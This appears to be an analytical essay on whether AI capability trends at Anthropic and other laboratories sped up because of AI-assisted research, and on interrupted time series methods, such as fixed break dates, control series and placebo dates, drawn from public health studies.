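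Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Allowing for these and other sources of error, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

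On METR's chart, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, almost exactly the slope that Anthropic had found in April with the break at Opus 4.5. The two estimates share some early models, but another six months of data could easily have made them differ. The steeper April slope, 67 points a year, would have added more than 33 points in those six months, which is more than METR's trend adds in a year.

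The new data also make a simple level shift unlikely. The old rate would have added about 15 points in a year, and a jump of 5.8 points brings that to 21, well short of 29. But a jump combined with a smaller change of slope remains possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted well.

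The sample is also smaller than it looks. Two unreleased models on the chart share dates with public models and score within 2 points of them. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the models in a pair are not separate evidence about the trend.

METR's dividing date is six months before Mythos Preview was announced. METR chose the date when the later scores already existed, but it still suggests that the speed-up began before the model that drew attention to it.

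### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. This partly agrees with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. The break may have begun with human advances, and AI assistance may have kept the pace high afterwards.

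If AI supplies 80% of the extra progress, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. That would require a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity on Todd's figures, which matches the staff estimate for Mythos Preview, but an 18-fold gain on Anthropic's April figures. Either productivity affects progress more strongly than Anthropic assumed in April, or productivity has risen far beyond what its staff reported then, or METR's 80% is too high.

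Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up have also moved towards 2. In its public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that report called a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The estimates are so close to 2 that the answer depends on which earlier period is used for comparison.

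A rival explanation doesn't involve AI assistance. In the online thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argues in a comment posted after METR's assessment that OpenAI's models produced the 2024 break in the public index, while Anthropic's showed no speed-up that year. The slope of Anthropic's trend then roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company would therefore have sped up once, and the late-2025 break may be the delayed effect of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning.

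This explanation fits the results for the whole industry. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4, as expected if some of those developers had already sped up before October 2025. METR says the gap could also exist because its earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. In the public index, records set through June 2026 also stayed close to the line fitted in 2025, so the frontier as a whole showed no clear second break by then.

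The weak point of this explanation is timing. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's dividing date. The explanation holds only if Anthropic expanded this kind of training long after starting it, which figures for its compute spending could confirm or refute.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

If AI assistance had sped up research throughout the industry, other leading laboratories should have seen a similar change. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) instead found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI had automated parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to increases in its compute and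 investment.

Like Anthropic in April, DeepMind had a new model above an otherwise steady trend line, and it too attributed the jump to something other than AI assistance. Only later models can show whether Argon was a one-off jump, just as the evidence for a lasting change at Anthropic came mainly from the models after Mythos Preview.

DeepMind's result is moderate evidence against a general acceleration caused by AI, because AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code too. It is not decisive because people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes, Anthropic may have automated more of its research, and the two companies use different internal indices.

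A month later, by contrast, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reportedly called AI's help in improving its successors a significant factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). AI can help significantly without changing the slope, for instance if it offsets the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. A chief executive's explanation of recent success is also weaker evidence of a trend break than an index followed over time.

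## When a causal story can fix the date of a break in advance

In all five AI cases, analysts settled on a break date after seeing the data, and most of the explanations came later still. Medical researchers often start with a known date, such as the day a government bans smoking in restaurants, and then test whether hospital admissions changed at that point. This design is called an *interrupted time series*, and its rules show what a causal explanation needs before an analyst can treat its date as known.

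### Four things to settle before looking

*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) requires a clear division between the period before the cause and the period after it. A law provides this division because it takes effect on a known day. A change that spreads slowly can also qualify if records show when the spread began and ended. For an AI trend, those records have to come from a source other than the trend data, so a researcher could date the switch to GPUs from sales of GPUs to laboratories but not from a bend in training compute.

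The researcher also has to state the lag between cause and effect. Lopez Bernal and colleagues contrast heart attacks, where the acute risk falls soon after exposure to smoke ends, with lung cancer, where the delay is long and variable. For a slow outcome like lung cancer, they suggest studying an intermediate outcome, such as the share of people who smoke. Similarly, an AI researcher could look for the effect of a new training method in how laboratories divide their compute, which should change before benchmark scores do.

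The next decision is what shape of change to expect. The usual model allows for a jump and a new slope:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (t - T) X_t$$

Here $X_t$ is 0 before the break date $T$ and 1 afterwards, so $\beta_2$ is the jump and $\beta_3$ is the change in slope. A researcher who expects only one of these leaves out the other term. If the effect should take six months to appear, $T$ is six months after the cause. (The tutorial originally had $t$ in place of $t - T$ in the last term. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020), in a *Corrigendum to* the tutorial, fixed this, because $\beta_2$ would otherwise measure the gap between the two lines at the start of the series instead of at the break.)

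Lopez Bernal and colleagues insist that researchers choose the shape and lag of the expected effect from what they know about the mechanism. Choosing them from the outcome data makes researchers more likely to mistake a random fluctuation for an effect.

Finally, the explanation should imply that some series will change and others will not. A smoking ban should reduce heart attacks but not broken arms. If both fall in the same month, something else probably happened, such as a change in how hospitals record admissions.

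### A smoking ban with a known date

Italy banned smoking in public places on 10 January 2005. Francesco Barone-Adesi and colleagues studied the ban's effect on hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks. They expected an immediate drop in admissions and no change in the slope of the trend, because earlier research suggested that the acute risks of passive smoking disappear soon after exposure ends.

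Lopez Bernal and colleagues reanalyse these data as their worked example. The series has 36 months before the ban and 23 after it, with 600 to 1,100 admissions a month. They fit a trend with a jump in January 2005 and find that admissions were about 11% lower than they would have been without the ban. After they allow for extra variability in the monthly counts, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 16%.

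The raw counts fell by much less, from 10,378 in 2004 to 9,802 in 2005, or 5.6%. The estimate is twice as large because admissions had been rising, and the model compares the months after the ban with the old trend extended forward. About half of the estimated effect therefore depends on assuming that admissions would have kept rising at the same rate.

A known date also does not rule out other causes that arrived around the same time. Lopez Bernal and colleagues mention a new blood test for heart damage, which Italian hospitals had been adopting since 2000, and a possible healthy-eating campaign.

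### Control series and placebo dates

A *control series* is a series that the proposed cause should not affect but rival causes probably would. For the smoking ban, it could be coronary admissions in a neighbouring country without a ban.

Scotland's minimum price for alcohol is a good example. Since 1 May 2018, shops and bars there have had to charge at least 50 pence per unit of alcohol. *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations* (Wyper, Mackay and colleagues, 2023) compared Scotland with England, which had no minimum price, from 2012 to the end of 2020. The last ten months of the data fall in the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted hospitals and drinking habits in both countries. With Scottish data alone, it would have been very hard to separate the effect of the price from that of the pandemic.

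The same policy shows that a cause with an exact date can have a gradual effect rather than a sudden jump. *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research*, a guide to planning such studies, models the effect on hospital admissions as a gradual change of slope, because people take time to change what they buy and drink.

Researchers should choose the control without looking at how it behaved after the event. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* evaluated a reform that applied only to England. It used Scotland as the control because Scottish data had been more stable than Welsh data before the reform, and also reported the results using Wales instead.

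A *placebo date* is a date on which nothing relevant happened. The analyst runs the same test at many placebo dates, and if it often finds effects as large as the one at the real date, the method finds breaks too easily. Placebo tests work best on data from before the event, because later data already contain the real effect.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues print enough monthly counts for a crude version of this test. Between the six months before each date and the six months after it, coronary admissions fell by 4.3% at the ban and by 2.1% at July 2004, when nothing happened. The largest fall, 6.5%, comes at April 2005, so an analyst who used the test to search for the date would have dated the ban's effect three months late. One likely reason for the large April fall is that it compares a winter with a summer, and coronary admissions are seasonal. The test therefore needs a seasonal adjustment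 before anyone can trust it.

*Changes in serious infection and mortality among patients with ANCA-associated vasculitis* followed patients with a rare blood vessel disease through the pandemic, using both a control series and alternative break dates. In one version of the model, serious infections roughly halved in May 2020 (rate ratio 0.49, 95% interval 0.27 to 0.89). The control series, the rate at which patients dropped out of the study, barely changed (ratio 0.98). Moving the break date by one month sometimes gave an equally large effect, but moving it by two months weakened the effect.

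The control's interval runs from 0.54 to 1.78, so the dropout rate could have fallen by almost as much as infections did without the study detecting it. The lack of a detected change is therefore weak evidence that the rate held steady.

### One test can still depend on the data

An analyst can fix the date beforehand and still let the data influence the result through other choices. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain how this happens to careful researchers who run only one test. They write $T$ for the test, $y$ for the data and $\phi$ for the choices behind the test, such as which observations to leave out, and they distinguish four procedures:

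| Procedure | Notation |
|---|---|
| A single standard test | $T(y)$ |
| One test, with all choices fixed before seeing the data | $T(y;\phi)$ |
| One test, with choices that depend on the data | $T(y;\phi(y))$ |
| Many tests, of which the researcher reports the best | $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$ |

Researchers can run only one test without having fixed their choices in advance. If the data had looked different, they might have run a different and equally reasonable test. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed when there is no effect, so it depends on what they would have done with other data. Researchers accused of running many tests often miss this when they reply, truthfully, that they ran only one.

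In Gelman and Loken's example, a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a math test depending on whether its questions concern health care or the military. The researcher could explain a pattern found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. Either result would seem to confirm the original theory, and the researcher could report it after running only one test.

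The claim that reasoning models sped up AI progress leaves the analyst at least as much freedom. The effect could be a jump, a new slope or both. It could start at o1-preview's release, some months earlier because laboratories had the method before the public did, or some months later because rivals needed time to copy it. The analyst could use METR's time horizon or the ECI, and could include all models or only those that set records. Together, these choices allow 36 reasonable analyses. If choosing one after looking at the chart is equivalent to running only five independent tests, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to 23%.

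Gelman and Loken consider it normal scientific work to refine a hypothesis after seeing the data, but they object to taking the resulting p-value at face value. They add that the problem is small when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. The faster growth in training compute after about 2010 is large enough to show up under almost any set of analysis choices, but its exact date depends on those choices.

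### What a search throws away

Despite these warnings, analysts don't always need to search for the date of a break and accept the higher threshold. For the Italian smoking ban, a search would be silly because it would discard the known start date.

Searching for the date of a break, instead of fixing it in advance, considerably reduces a test's power in a short series. Suppose a test at the correct date would detect a level shift in the middle of a series 80% of the time. By a rough calculation from Andrews's thresholds, a search over the middle 70% of the series would detect the same shift only about 60% of the time. Restoring the 80% detection rate would take around 40% more observations. A health researcher might be able to obtain more months of records, but an analyst with 17 record-setting models can only wait for new ones.

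The date does not have to be exactly right, either. If it is off by a tenth of the length of the series, a test at that date still detects the same level shift about 63% of the time, which is no worse than searching for the date. If it is off by a fifth, the test detects the shift only 45% of the time. In a five-year series, a date that is right to within six months is therefore worth using, but searching is better than using a date that is off by a year.

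Lopez Bernal and colleagues also warn that studies with few observations or small expected effects may lack the power to detect an effect, and they recommend checking this in advance by simulation. For AI trends, such a simulation would often show that a search has little chance of finding a modest break, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that there was none.

This is a good argument for using outside knowledge, but it helps only analysts who have some, and the doubt about the 1973 oil shock was whether analysts had any.

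### Between a fixed date and a free search

One compromise is to give each possible date a *prior probability*, meaning how likely the analyst considers it before seeing the series. After fitting the same kind of line at every date, the analyst updates these probabilities roughly as follows:

$$P(T \mid \text{data}) \propto P(T) \times \mathrm{SSE}(T)^{-n/2}$$

With the 17 records in Epoch AI's original ECI analysis, the kink on 8 April 2024 has a sum of squared errors of 138, and one on 12 September has 159. The data therefore favour April by $(159/138)^{8.5}$, or about 3.3 to 1. This evidence is weak enough that someone who had already considered September five times as likely as April would still favour September, by 3 to 2.

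A prior over break dates also accounts for having searched many dates. Suppose a break in one particular month fits the data 50 times as well as no break, while a break in any of 23 other months fits only as well as no break. If the analyst had named that one month in advance, the evidence for a break would be 50 to 1. If all 24 months had seemed equally likely beforehand, the evidence would be the average across the months, (50 + 23)/24, or about 3 to 1.

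Finding someone to supply the prior is difficult, because an analyst who has seen the bend will tend to give more weight to dates near it, and the formula cannot correct for that. It would be better to ask a historian of computing who knows when laboratories bought GPUs but has never seen the compute chart.

If the cause takes effect over a period, an analyst can use a window instead of a single day. *Association of State Opioid Duration Limits With Postoperative Opioid Prescribing* did this for limits on how many days' supply of opioids doctors could prescribe. For Massachusetts, it counted July 2014 to February 2016 as the period before the limit and left out March 2016 as a *washout* month.

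The same approach works for deep learning. Leaving out 2010 and 2011 gives a doubling time of 21.3 months before the window and 5.7 months after it, without requiring a choice between the two dates. But it also discards the seven systems in the window, which provide much of the information about when growth changed. A window is therefore useful to an analyst who wants to know how much the trend changed but does not need to know exactly when.

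Analysts can also report the results for every plausible date. *Political instability and child anemia in Peru* does this for the share of Peruvian children with anaemia, which fell quickly until 2010 and then levelled off. Its main analysis puts a break in 2017, and the alternatives include 2016 and 2018. The middle column of this table shows the difference between two of the study's reported slopes.

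| Break year | Reported slope change (points a year) | Change from the slope just before the break | Gap from the old trend in 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.19 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 2017 | 3.83 | 0.44 | −1.4 |
| 2018 | 3.69 | 1.00 | 1.4 |

The reported slope change is large and statistically significant for all three break years, but the figures show that it compares the years after the break with 2006 to 2010, when anaemia was falling quickly. Most of the change therefore reflects the levelling-off around 2011, long before the proposed break. Compared with the flat years just before the break, the slope changed by only 0.2 to 1.0 points a year, and the sign of the gap in 2024 depends on the break date. Testing several dates shows which conclusions depend on the date, but it doesn't correct a comparison with the wrong period.

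The most reliable option is to register the date of the break before the data exist. The analyst publishes the series, how to calculate it, the rule for including models, and a control series. The analyst also states the expected date, lag, shape and size of the change, and sets a day for judging the result.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. That is too vague to test, but a forecaster could predict that Anthropic's best AECI score, calculated with the benchmarks and formula of November 2026, will rise by more than 29 points (roughly the recent annual rate) by November 2027. The forecaster could also predict that, if AI assistance is the cause, other laboratories' scores will rise faster too, since they also use AI in their research.

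Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration leaves out some of these details, including a formula for measuring progress, so Cotra and the company can disagree about whether it has been met. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, but reports that the company wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### How the AI cases measure up

No one stated a lag in advance for any of the explanations in the five AI cases. The table compares the explanations on the other three requirements.

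| Case | Date of the cause | Shape the cause implies | Control series |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and training compute | Contest in autumn 2012; GPU use spread over about a decade | GPUs: a jump. More spending: a new slope | None |
| AlphaGo and large-scale systems | Match in October 2015; no date for larger budgets | A separate, higher trend | Ordinary systems, but sorted by compute itself |
| o1 and METR's time horizon | Release on 12 September 2024; start of the new training unknown | A jump, perhaps with a temporary new slope | Models without built-in reasoning, compared afterwards |
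| Reasoning models and the ECI | As for o1 | A jump, perhaps with a new slope | WeirdML, explained afterwards |
| Claude Mythos Preview and the AECI | Announcement in April 2026; AI assistance grew gradually | Larger model: a jump. AI assistance: a new slope | Other laboratories' models |

Most of the proposed causes lack exact dates, even though the landmarks all have them. A release date shows only that a laboratory had a method by then. For reasoning models, a window is therefore more suitable than a single day. It could begin when laboratories first trained such models at scale, which they could establish from their own records, and end when several of them had released one.

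Epoch AI's original search put the ECI speed-up in April 2024, but its current trend line for reasoning models starts in September 2024, when the first one was released. The later date has the better causal argument, but Epoch AI chose it after seeing the scores.

Among the reasoning-model cases, WeirdML comes closest to a control series. If Epoch AI had predicted in advance that progress on WeirdML would not speed up, the result would have been some evidence that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up elsewhere. It would not have been strong evidence, because the early data cover too short a period to rule out a change. The dropout rate in the vasculitis study has a similar problem.

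Anthropic ran what amounts to a placebo test for Mythos Preview by recalculating its index at each earlier release, but it did not publish the results. The AlphaGo break is the weakest by these standards, because Sevilla and colleagues used training compute both to define the two groups and to show that they differed.

Epoch AI's catch-up explanation for a less famous break, the 2020 slowdown in the training compute of language models, comes closest to meeting the standards. It gives both a date and a new slope without a search for a bend in the data. It also implies that compute at the overall frontier should not slow down at the same time. Epoch AI proposed the explanation only after its search had found the break, but someone could have worked out all three predictions in 2018.
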